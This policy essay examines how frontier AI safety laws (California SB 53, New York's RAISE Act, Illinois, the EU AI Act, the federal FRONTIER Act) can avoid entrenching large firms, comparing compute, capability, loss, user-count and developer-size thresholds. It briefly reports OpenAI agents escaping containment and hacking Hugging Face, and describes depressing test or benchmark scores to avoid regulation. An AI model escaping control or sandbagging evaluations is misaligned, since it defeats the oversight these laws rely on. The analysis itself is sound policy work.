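# Designing frontier AI safety laws that also protect competition

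## What the law must achieve, and how safety rules can favour large firms

Frontier AI safety laws place legal duties on the companies that develop the most capable AI models. California enacted the first such law in the United States in 2025, and New York and Illinois followed. The European Union has its own rules for general-purpose models, and a federal bill is before Congress. Supporters want these laws to prevent disasters, but critics fear they will also shelter the largest AI companies from competition. Debate over almost every bill now includes drafting choices that might prevent this.

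A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) treats frontier models as the top tier of foundation models, which take very large amounts of data and computing power to build and can serve many different uses. "Most capable" is hard to define in a statute, so US laws usually rely on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning.

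The same bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping from control.

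The usual legal response is the safety framework, a developer's published account of how it assesses and reduces such risks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes. It finds four duties in all of them: to adopt a framework, assess risks, mitigate them, and publish the framework, with redactions if needed.

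So the law's first aim is to reduce catastrophic risks. Its second is to avoid giving extra protection to incumbents, the firms that already lead in frontier AI or in the cloud, chip and software markets around it. This second aim is modest, because it requires only that the safety rules make incumbents' position no harder to contest than before. The law need not break up incumbents or subsidise challengers, the smaller or newer developers that compete with incumbents or try to.

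Frontier AI developers already compete with one another, and a safety law could weaken that competition. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, cites research in which five or six companies have traded the technical lead, with another ten close behind. By its account, quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80% since 2023. Safety and competition do not always conflict. Bommasani and colleagues expect greater transparency to advance competition as well as accountability. A small developer with a good safety record benefits from any trusted way to prove it.

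### Regulatory capture, and entrenchment without it

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry steers rules or regulators towards its own interests. In the economist George Stigler's explanation, a small, well-organised group with much at stake will lobby the legislators who oversee its industry. Bruce Yandle, another economist, added the idea of the "Bootlegger and Baptist" coalition. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales out of conviction, and bootleggers supported them because the bans closed their legal competitors for a day.

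The R Street Institute casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists and the leading developers as the bootleggers. It argues that leading firms under heavy competitive pressure have a reason to want rules that raise their rivals' costs, though this doesn't show that they have obtained such rules. The institute doesn't accuse the advocates of bad faith, and it allows that the companies may share their concerns.

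A rule can entrench incumbents, meaning it makes their position harder to contest, even without regulatory capture. A legislature that no firm had lobbied could still write a rule that burdens small firms most.

### Four routes from a safety rule to entrenchment

The simplest way safety rules can favour large firms is by imposing fixed compliance costs, which take a larger share of a smaller firm's revenue. For example, two hypothetical firms might each have to spend $5 million a year on compliance staff, a safety framework and an auditor. That is 0.025% of revenue for an incumbent with $20 billion a year, but 5% for a challenger with $100 million. If each firm's profit before these costs were a tenth of its revenue, the incumbent would lose 0.25% of its profit and the challenger would lose half. Real costs are not wholly fixed, since a company with more models has more to test, but even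 if the incumbent had to spend $20 million, that would be only 0.1% of its revenue.

Comparing compliance costs with revenue may overstate the problem, though, because frontier developers spend heavily long before they earn much. The safety framework and audit duties in the U.S. House of Representatives bill apply only to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. Over the same period, the hypothetical compliance cost would total $15 million, or at most 1.5% of that spending. That is a real expense, but the price of computing is much more likely to keep a challenger out.

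Penalties, like costs, can fall harder on smaller firms. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports that EU fines on providers of general-purpose models can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the maximum fine stays at €15 million, so it is a larger share of turnover for smaller providers. For a provider with €100 million in turnover, it is 15%.

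Permission requirements burden developers through delay rather than direct expense. A developer that only has to publish documents can release its model once they are ready, but one that needs approval must also wait for someone else to decide. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a challenger spends $20 million a month and has enough cash for one year. A three-month review before its first release would use up $60 million, a quarter of that cash, while an incumbent under the same review could keep selling last year's model.

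No US state law in force imposes such a requirement, but the idea has prominent supporters. OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS. Senate negotiators wanted the federal government to have the power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, favours an agency modelled on the US aviation regulator that could stop a release outright (The Next Web, *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would begin with voluntary reviews under an industry-funded body. Critics of these plans point out that large laboratories already have the lawyers, security teams and Washington contacts for a demanding certification process, while startups and open-source developers do not.

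However, the delays to date have hit the leading firms. The Next Web reported that within five weeks in 2026, Washington restricted or delayed Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6, over fears about cyberattacks. A permission rule does not automatically favour incumbents, but a long enough review usually will, because they can better afford to wait.

Standards can also favour large firms, though more slowly and less visibly. Frontier AI statutes leave much of how models are tested to practice outside the law. The House bill, for instance, requires large developers to explain how they incorporate "widely-accepted" national, international and industry approaches into their frameworks. The leading companies have most of the relevant experience, so their practices can become the standard for everyone. A challenger with a different design may then fail a test that was not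 written for that design. For example, a developer that lets users download its model cannot monitor their conversations as the owner of a hosted chatbot can.

The record of US state legislation is consistent with this worry but does not prove it. CSIS found that the most demanding bills failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Brookings, another think tank, takes a more favourable view, arguing that much of California's law levels the playing field by codifying what major companies already claim to do. Both readings can be right, because such a law makes careless large firms follow the practices of their more careful rivals, but compliance costs least for the firms whose practices it copied.

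A legislature can leave technical standards out of the statute. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, counts this among the merits of the FRONTIER Act, which would license independent verification organisations, private bodies that judge whether a developer's safety practices are adequate. This should help the rules keep up with the technology, but it also moves the writing of standards out of the legislature to a place where fewer people are watching. Late standards also leave companies unsure how to show that they comply, as the law firm Cooley says happened when key standards for the EU's "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category from general-purpose models, were not ready in time. In the meantime, a company with staff on the drafting committees can guess better than one that has to wait for the published text.

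The remaining route is privileged contact with regulators. Much of this contact meets a legitimate need, because officials know less about frontier models than the people who build them. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, complains that the public relies almost entirely on what developers choose to disclose. Its author works at Fathom, the group behind the independent verification model, and so has an interest in making this argument. R Street adds that incumbents have already paid the cost of organising politically, whereas companies that don't yet exist have no lobbyists.

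Large AI developers are in close contact with government. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests frontier models, has agreements on pre-release evaluation with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI published a blueprint for federal law on 2 June 2026, the same week its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the blueprint would write recent and pending state laws into federal law, which would then preempt (displace) the state laws. In Illinois, a local station, Rewind 93.5, reported that late amendments to the state's bill addressed concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state emergency agency and Secure AI, a safety group. The amendments clarified auditors' qualifications and the protection of proprietary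 information, which smaller developers would also want. Such access is a reason to examine the final text closely, but it isn't by itself evidence that the text is bad.

Industry influence can also lead to too little regulation. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act, he said that many in Washington are "captive to special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation", according to the Daily Herald. He was promoting his own law, but his reasoning is the same as Stigler's.

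### The competing positions

Safety advocates tend to think that size thresholds resolve the competition concern, and they are right about costs, because a firm outside the law pays nothing to comply. Congressman Scott Franklin, who co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, said in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that the bill covers only the handful of companies with the most powerful models and leaves startups free to build. AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, welcomed the bill's auditing provisions and narrower preemption in remarks carried by Capitol Releases. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group opposed an earlier draft, but on the grounds that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

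Thresholds can reduce safety by exempting dangerous models. A separate Illinois bill includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future.

Antimonopoly advocates want to limit concentrated private economic power, and they doubt that exempting small firms is enough. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, comes close to their view. He rejects the claim that AI needs no regulation, and warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. The advocates' best argument is that a size threshold can spare a small firm the cost of an audit and the wait for approval, but does not change who writes the audit standard or whom the regulator consults. A challenger that grows past the threshold therefore faces rules that its largest rivals helped to shape. For this reason, the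 advocates also ask for structural limits on what dominant firms may own and on their role in making the rules.

Startup investors and free-market critics oppose most such laws. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against California's SB 1047, a more demanding bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. Frazier and Thierer, in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, argue that costly state rules will derail innovation. Their most persuasive point is that compliance costs can repeat from state to state. If three states each made entirely separate demands costing $5 million, the hypothetical challenger would pay 15% of its revenue instead of 5%. In practice the demands overlap. New York amended its law to share some key definitions with California's, though other provisions still differ markedly, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026),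 a note from the law firm Wiley.

These critics want different things. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, sees possible benefits in a federal framework, provided that it preempts state laws. R Street prefers private governance, in which insurers, certifiers and voluntary bodies compete to set rules. That competition might well limit capture, but private rule-making has incumbents too. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft helped to found the Partnership on AI, one of R Street's examples.

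Developers that support regulation answer the charge of self-interest by pointing to the narrow scope of the rules they propose. Anthropic said its own legislative proposal "applies only to the largest AI systems and developers". A careful company has good reason to want such a law, because testing takes money and time, and a company that tests voluntarily can lose ground to a rival that doesn't. A common duty removes that disadvantage. This argument works well for duties confined to the largest firms, but it is weaker for a new certification or standards body, whose methods may spread to developers the law does not cover. Outsiders cannot settle the question of motive, and R Street's theory does not depend on it. Lorica (2026), a sceptic of new regulation, argues in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* that laboratories should not write their own rules, although regulators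 will need their technical input. Many in the other camps could accept that position.

### The main laws and bills in December 2026

Only some of the disputed measures have taken effect. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) lists the effective dates of the three state laws, including the later date when the Illinois audit duty starts. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) describes the EU's postponement of its high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028. The postponement left the duties on general-purpose models in place. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* record, from September 2026, shows the federal bill pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill will lapse if the current Congress does not pass it before ending in early January 2027.

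| Instrument | Status | Date |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted, not yet in force | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, not yet in force | Takes effect 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | In force, with enforcement powers | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
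| Federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Bill, pending in committee at last record | Introduced 23 July 2026 |

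## Choosing a measure of which models are covered

A frontier AI law needs a test that picks out the few models it covers from many thousands. Legislators in Europe and the United States have mostly chosen training compute, largely because developers can estimate it in advance and auditors can check it afterwards. A developer has to reserve chips before it trains a large model, so it knows roughly how much computation the run will take. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, makes both points in an essay written with contributors from Google DeepMind. Epoch AI also expects the most capable models to keep coming from the developers that spend most on compute.

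A compute threshold can help protect competition because large training runs are expensive. A firm that can't afford one falls outside the law without applying for an exemption or testing its models.

The number of operations is only an indirect measure of danger. It matters because models built with more computation have usually been more capable, and most disputes about the measure are about how far that is still true.

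### Counting the operations

For language models, a simple approximation gives the compute of the main training run:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numerical values that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments from which the model learns. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter, of which about two (a multiplication and an addition) are used to make a prediction and about four to work out how to correct the model. Many large models use only some of their parameters on any one token, and for them the formula counts only these active parameters.

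Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion active parameters on 80 trillion tokens. The run takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (8 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations, which is 4% below the US threshold of 10^26. The developer then adds reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for better attempts. If this takes 10% more computation, the total rises to 1.056 × 10^26 and the model exceeds the threshold.

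Whether a model is covered can depend on how the law defines that last 10%. In reinforcement learning, the model first generates attempts, and the developer then trains it on them. If generation took two-thirds of the extra computation and a law counted only the training, the total would be 9.92 × 10^25, and the same model would not be covered. California's SB 53 counts reinforcement learning but does not specify whether that includes generating the attempts.

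The EU sets its levels much lower than the United States.

| Training compute | Where it applies | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | EU, in the European Commission's 2025 guidelines | One indication that a model is general-purpose |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | Presumption of systemic risk, with added safety duties |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53 and the federal FRONTIER Act | The model meets the compute test for a frontier model |

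The hypothetical model would be at nearly ten times the EU's upper threshold but still below California's. The thresholds also have different legal effects. A provider in the EU can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite passing 10^25, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below it. California's threshold is part of the definition, so a developer can dispute how much compute was used but not whether a model above the threshold is covered.

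### What goes into the total

Developers now use a good deal of compute outside the main training run, and laws differ on how much of it they count. SB 53 counts reinforcement learning, later fine-tuning and other material modifications.

It is less settled whether to count the computation used to generate synthetic data, which is training text written by another model. Epoch AI notes that the EU counts it, whereas President Biden's 2023 executive order, which used the 10^26 figure before the state laws did, left it out. Generating the data for Microsoft's phi-4 model took an unusually high share of computation, about a quarter as much as pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text. Adding the same proportion to the hypothetical model would bring its total to 1.2 × 10^26, even without any reinforcement learning.

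Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", opens a wider gap. The student picks up much of the teacher's ability with far less compute. In Epoch AI's early example, DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. Existing policies typically count only the compute used to train the student. An incumbent that has already trained a very large teacher can release a series of strong models that each fall below the threshold, while a challenger with no teacher has to pay for the whole training run and may cross it. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 addressed this by also covering models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million.

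Many challengers start from a model that someone else has trained and released. If the original developer's training compute counted towards their total, even light fine-tuning could turn a start-up into a frontier developer. California avoids this by counting only the computing power the developer itself has used. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another's model becomes its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For the hypothetical model, that would be 3.2 × 10^25 operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning needs. Both rules protect small firms that build on open models, and a law that copied the 10^26 figure without either rule would leave those firms without that protection.

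### How the compute thresholds have aged

When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training made up 90–99% of all training compute, according to Epoch AI, and more pre-training reliably produced a more capable model. Reinforcement learning has since weakened the link between training compute and capability. Epoch AI believes OpenAI built o1, a reasoning model, on GPT-4o with probably less than 10% more compute. GPT-4o scored 48% on a test of graduate-level science questions and 50% on hard mathematics problems, while o1 scored 77% and 95%. Epoch AI thinks the scores would barely have moved if OpenAI had spent the same compute on more pre-training. Tools such as web search and coding software also make a model more capable without adding to its training compute.

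Developers have also learned to get more from each operation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations when Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 would take about 1.7 × 10^25 one year later and about 2.8 × 10^24 two years later. Roughly 15 months after a law set a fixed threshold, developers could reach the same capability with a tenth of the threshold's operations.

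Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. The LessWrong user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, quotes the statement as saying that many "used considerably less", and reports Anthropic's clarification that the total includes reinforcement learning. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the models' compute have typically been too high.

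Anthropic can still be covered by California's law, which treats a company as a frontier developer once it has trained, or begun to train, a single model above the line, and "most" allows for several. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, reads the statement as consistent with Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26. Kaplan's disclosure gives no total for each model, so it doesn't show which, if any, fall below the EU's 10^25, and it is not evidence about OpenAI or Google.

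The disclosure does affect how individual models are treated. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. A model trained with less than 10^26 operations does not meet that definition, however capable it is, so Anthropic could release one that advances the frontier without having to publish a report. Anthropic may publish one anyway, but the statute was meant to end the reliance on voluntary reporting.

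Legislators meant the compute threshold to spare small firms, but it now also spares any large firm with efficient methods. If an incumbent's methods are twice as efficient as a challenger's, the incumbent might build a model with 6 × 10^25 operations that the challenger needs 1.2 × 10^26 to match. The compute test covers the challenger's model but not the incumbent's. Size tiers can lighten the challenger's duties, but they don't bring the incumbent's model under the law.

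A lower threshold would cover more of these models, and Anthropic has proposed one. Its draft federal bill, which reached the press in October 2026, would set the threshold at 10^25. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said the draft translates its existing policy ideas into legislative language, in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

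David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He wrote that some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He later said the proposed threshold was about a hundredth of the compute of leading models, which EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) gives as roughly 10^27 FLOPs.

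Kaplan's disclosure weakens that comparison. If most of the year's Claude models used less than 10^26 operations, they are within a factor of ten of the proposed threshold. Sacks's word "eventually" is easier to defend, because each year more developers will be able to afford 10^25 operations.

### How many models a threshold will catch

Two forecasts from spring 2025 estimate how quickly that will happen. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, started with the total computation available for AI worldwide and assumed it would grow about 4.1-fold a year. They allocated 40% of it to training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided this among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 296 notable models from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90% of training compute went to models that used at least a tenth as much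 as the largest. They varied the uncertain inputs, such as the share taken by the single largest run, to produce a range.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) started instead from how much developers invest in the largest training run, and worked through conservative, median and aggressive scenarios. It counted a model and its later post-trained versions as one model.

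| Forecast | Models counted | By | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | Above 10^25 | End of 2028 | 165 | 103–306 (90% interval) |
| Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26 | End of 2028 | 81 | 45–148 (90% interval) |
| Epoch AI | Above 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 30 | About 10–80 (scenarios) |
| Epoch AI | Above 10^26 | 2030 | 235 | 61–528 (scenarios) |

Neither forecast gives the number of companies that a particular law would cover. A large developer may release several of these models in a year, and some models will come from developers that never offer them in the EU or the United States. Both forecasts rely on Epoch AI's database of public compute estimates. If the estimates for Claude were too high, others may be too, and the number of models above 10^26 would reach the forecast levels later.

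The forecasts and Kaplan's disclosure describe opposite failures of a fixed threshold, and both can occur at once. As computing gets cheaper, the threshold covers more large but unremarkable models, some of them from challengers, and as methods improve, it misses more small but capable ones. Raising the threshold fixes the first problem but worsens the second, and lowering it does the reverse. A power to update the threshold is therefore useful, but it can't make compute a better proxy.

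Kumar and Manning also tested a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. It would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. This keeps the regulator's workload steady and exempts challengers that have fallen behind. However, applying it requires knowing the size of the largest run, which its developer may keep secret. Each firm's duties would also depend on its rivals' decisions. If a leading firm trained one enormous model, the threshold would rise enough to exempt some of its competitors' models, and perhaps its own efficient ones.

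### Testing what a model can do

Since legislators care about dangerous abilities, they could write the law to cover models that have them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how a developer might test whether a model helps people make biological weapons. The developer asks novices to simulate the main steps of an attack, some with access to the model and some without, and measures how much more often those with the model succeed. The result is a much better indication of danger than a count of operations.

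But the test is expensive and comes late. The developer can't run it until it has a model, so it won't know during training whether the law will apply. The developer also has the best access to the model and the most experienced staff, so in practice it will often run the test itself. If a high score brings legal duties, it has a reason to test less thoroughly. It could allow the model little time on each task, withhold useful tools or stop after a few attempts, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether a low score was due to the model or the testing.

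Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, said in a call for research proposals that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role that governance plans expect of them. That is a serious problem for a law that uses them to decide which models it covers, because two competent people applying the same test have to get the same answer.

A capability trigger applies the law to any dangerous model, whether it comes from an efficient challenger or an incumbent. This is right for safety, and no compute threshold can do it. However, challengers whose models turn out to be harmless still have to pay for a test to prove that they are exempt. A drafter can reduce this cost by requiring tests only above a set compute level. Epoch AI's essay similarly suggests using compute to identify models that deserve scrutiny, then using evaluations to help judge them.

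Benchmark scores are a quicker way to apply the same idea. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that anyone with access to the model can run in a few hours. But benchmarks become less useful for distinguishing between models as scores approach the maximum. The newsletter Understanding AI shows this with MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, but GPT-4.1 had reached only 90.2% by 2025. Scores much above 93% are impossible without cheating because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. A 2023 law covering every model that scored above 85% would have singled out frontier models for a year or two, but would now cover a great many ordinary ones.

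Developers usually have an incentive to inflate benchmark scores. But if a law covered models that scored above a threshold, firms near it would have a reason to lower their scores, for instance by training a model to do badly on the test questions. Keeping the questions secret would help, but the regulator would then have to run the test itself.

Combining many benchmarks into one index partly solves the problem of benchmarks ageing. The Epoch Capabilities Index statistically estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so new, harder tests can be added to the same scale when old ones become outdated. Anthropic has built its own version, largely from internal benchmarks. According to online notes entitled *Epoch AI*, scores from Anthropic's version are not directly comparable with the public ones. A statute would therefore have to name one index and someone independent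 to maintain it. Any company whose private tests were used in that index would gain influence over which of its rivals the law covered.

### Pretraining loss

Another possible measure is pretraining loss, which records how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. A lower loss means a better model. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and hold back at each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. He intended the limits to slow development, but a legislator could also use loss as a threshold for deciding which firms a law covers.

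The one clear advantage of loss over compute is that it reflects efficiency. A developer that gets twice as much from each operation will reach a lower loss with the same compute, so the incumbent with better algorithms could no longer avoid the law. The law would also cover an efficient challenger.

Kaplan wrote his article in reply. He values loss as a research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, summarises. Loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds, developers can shift the figure by changing the mix of training data or the format of the test, and a cap on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

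The figures that oaoage reproduces support the first point well. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (about 0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower index score (137 against 149). A law with a threshold between those two losses would have covered GPT-4.5 but not o3, the more capable model.

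Measurement is an even bigger obstacle for a statute. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each laboratory calculates loss on its own data and in its own units, so outsiders can compare only the shapes of the curves. A regulator could fix this by testing every model on the same secret set of texts, but it would need access to each developer's model before reinforcement learning. Even then, it would have a good measure of only the first stage of training.

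### Number of users

Legislators already count users when they regulate online platforms. The EU AI Act also considers reach in its rules for general-purpose models. The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, and this impact is one of the criteria for designating a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk.

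The provider of a hosted service knows how many accounts it has, and an auditor can check that number, but no one has a count of users for a model that anyone can download. Companies that reach the public through other firms' products can also undercount their users, since one business customer may serve millions of people.

Reach is a sensible measure for harms that grow with use, such as bad medical advice. It is a poor measure for catastrophic risk, because one malicious user may be enough to cause a catastrophe, and a model can cause damage during testing, before it has any customers. In 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody could have predicted this from the number of users. The existing law did not help much either, because California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's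 first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

A threshold based on the number of users exempts an efficient challenger that still has few customers, no matter how powerful its model is. It can also cover a popular start-up whose product runs on an incumbent's model, even though the start-up has not trained anything dangerous itself.

### Regulating the developer instead of the model

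All of these measures apply to one model at a time. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed attaching the duties to the large developer itself, with its yearly spending on AI research and development as one possible trigger. They argue that much of the risk arises from what a developer does as a whole, including how it guards its secrets and how it uses models that it never releases.

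This removes most of the accounting problems. The regulator no longer has to decide whether the operations used to train a teacher model count toward a model distilled from it, or which stage of training produced a capability, because the law covers the developer either way. The law would cover Kaplan's efficient models along with Anthropic's largest. The regulator can also work from financial accounts, which firms already prepare and auditors check. A company might try to split its research among subsidiaries or label it as something else, so the law has to combine affiliates' spending and carefully define which spending counts.

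Computing power can also serve as a company-level measure. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly disclose how they divide their total compute among uses, and that an independent auditor verify the figures. In its example, a company spends 64% on research into new capabilities and 19% on serving customers. The scheme is designed to slow AI development, but regulators could also use it to identify firms working at the frontier, by multiplying each company's research share by its total compute. The result would include compute spent on failed experiments, reward systems and synthetic data, which a count for a single model can miss. Kaplan's view gives this approach some support, since he still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

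A test based on the developer's size restricts competition least, because an efficient challenger is exempt from the law until it becomes large. That exemption also gives safety advocates reason to dislike the test. With efficiency improving sixfold a year, a company with modest spending could match last year's frontier, including its dangerous abilities, without having any duties under the law.

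Coverage therefore depends heavily on how a drafter combines the two kinds of test. California's heaviest duties apply only where a large developer has a frontier model, so a powerful model trained with less than 10^26 operations escapes them even if one of the richest companies in the field built it. A better design would cover the most capable models of any large developer, whatever their training compute, and would cover a smaller developer only if its model crossed a compute threshold and then showed dangerous capabilities in a test. Large developers would no longer benefit from keeping a model just below the threshold, and small ones would have to pay for testing only after an unusually large training run. A small developer could still build a dangerous model efficiently enough to stay below the threshold, so the law would also need a power to designate individual models.

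California is still deciding which companies to cover, and *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues, counts this among the early choices that will shape the state's approach for years. The state's own advisers have since recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, together with independent testing and verification, according to an announcement from the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Covering every company would leave no threshold to game, but it would also end the exemption that made compute an attractive measure. Unless the baseline is cheap to meet, small developers would bear the fixed costs that the 10^26 threshold has so far spared them.

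## Setting size tiers that spare smaller developers

Once drafters have defined a frontier model, they have to decide how much to require of each developer that trains one. California, New York, Illinois and the sponsors of the federal bill all chose size tiers. Every frontier developer has a few cheap duties, and only those above a revenue or spending limit have expensive ones. These limits are the main protection the laws offer challengers.

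Few companies in the bottom tier are small in the ordinary sense. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. The tiers therefore only sort companies that can pay for training on this scale.

### How California arrived at $500 million

SB 53 began without a test of company size. The version of 8 July 2025 defined a "large developer" as anyone who had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The bill's author agreed to add a minimum of $100 million in annual revenue to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, according to a July 2025 bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (*SB 53*, 2025). The analysis notes that Anthropic had recently used the same figure in its transparency proposal.

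By September the limit was $500 million. The committee's analysis that month lists the increase among several changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. Legislators also dropped the independent audits that were to start in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Instead of publishing risk assessments of models they use internally, developers would only have to send the state confidential summaries. The Attorney General lost the power to redefine which developers the law covers.

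The higher limit helped developers with revenue between $100 million and $500 million. Dropping the audits helped those above $500 million, because the higher limit would have exempted smaller developers from audits anyway. The lower penalty also helped the largest firms most, since a company with $20 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in less than half an hour.

The September amendments also added duties for smaller developers. In the July version, a developer below the revenue limit would have had none. The enacted text, which the legal archive AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53* (2025), gives every frontier developer some basic duties:

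- publish a short report with each new frontier model, giving its release date, languages, intended uses and similar details
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk
- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk
- refrain from silencing or punishing safety staff who report serious dangers

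A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise its risk assessments in each model report, and update the state every three months on risks from internal use. The revenue test covers the developer and its affiliates over the previous calendar year.

### What New York, Illinois and the EU chose

New York's original RAISE Act applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). In March 2026, Governor Hochul signed an amendment that replaced this test with California's $500 million revenue test for large developers. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *New York Amends the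 RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

This aligned the two states' rules, but it also changed which companies have the heavier duties. A laboratory that has raised billions of dollars and sold almost nothing would easily have met the original cost test, but it does not meet the revenue test.

The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must file a disclosure statement naming their main owners and pay a share of the regulator's costs. The act exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models.

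Illinois uses the same revenue limit but adds an annual independent audit, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies as the notable difference from the other two states. The framework duty and the audits both start in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The firm considers the three laws similar enough to form a de facto national standard. A challenger therefore has only one revenue limit to track across the three states.

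| Law or bill | Every frontier developer | Larger developers, in addition | Maximum civil penalty for breaking these duties |
|---|---|---|---|
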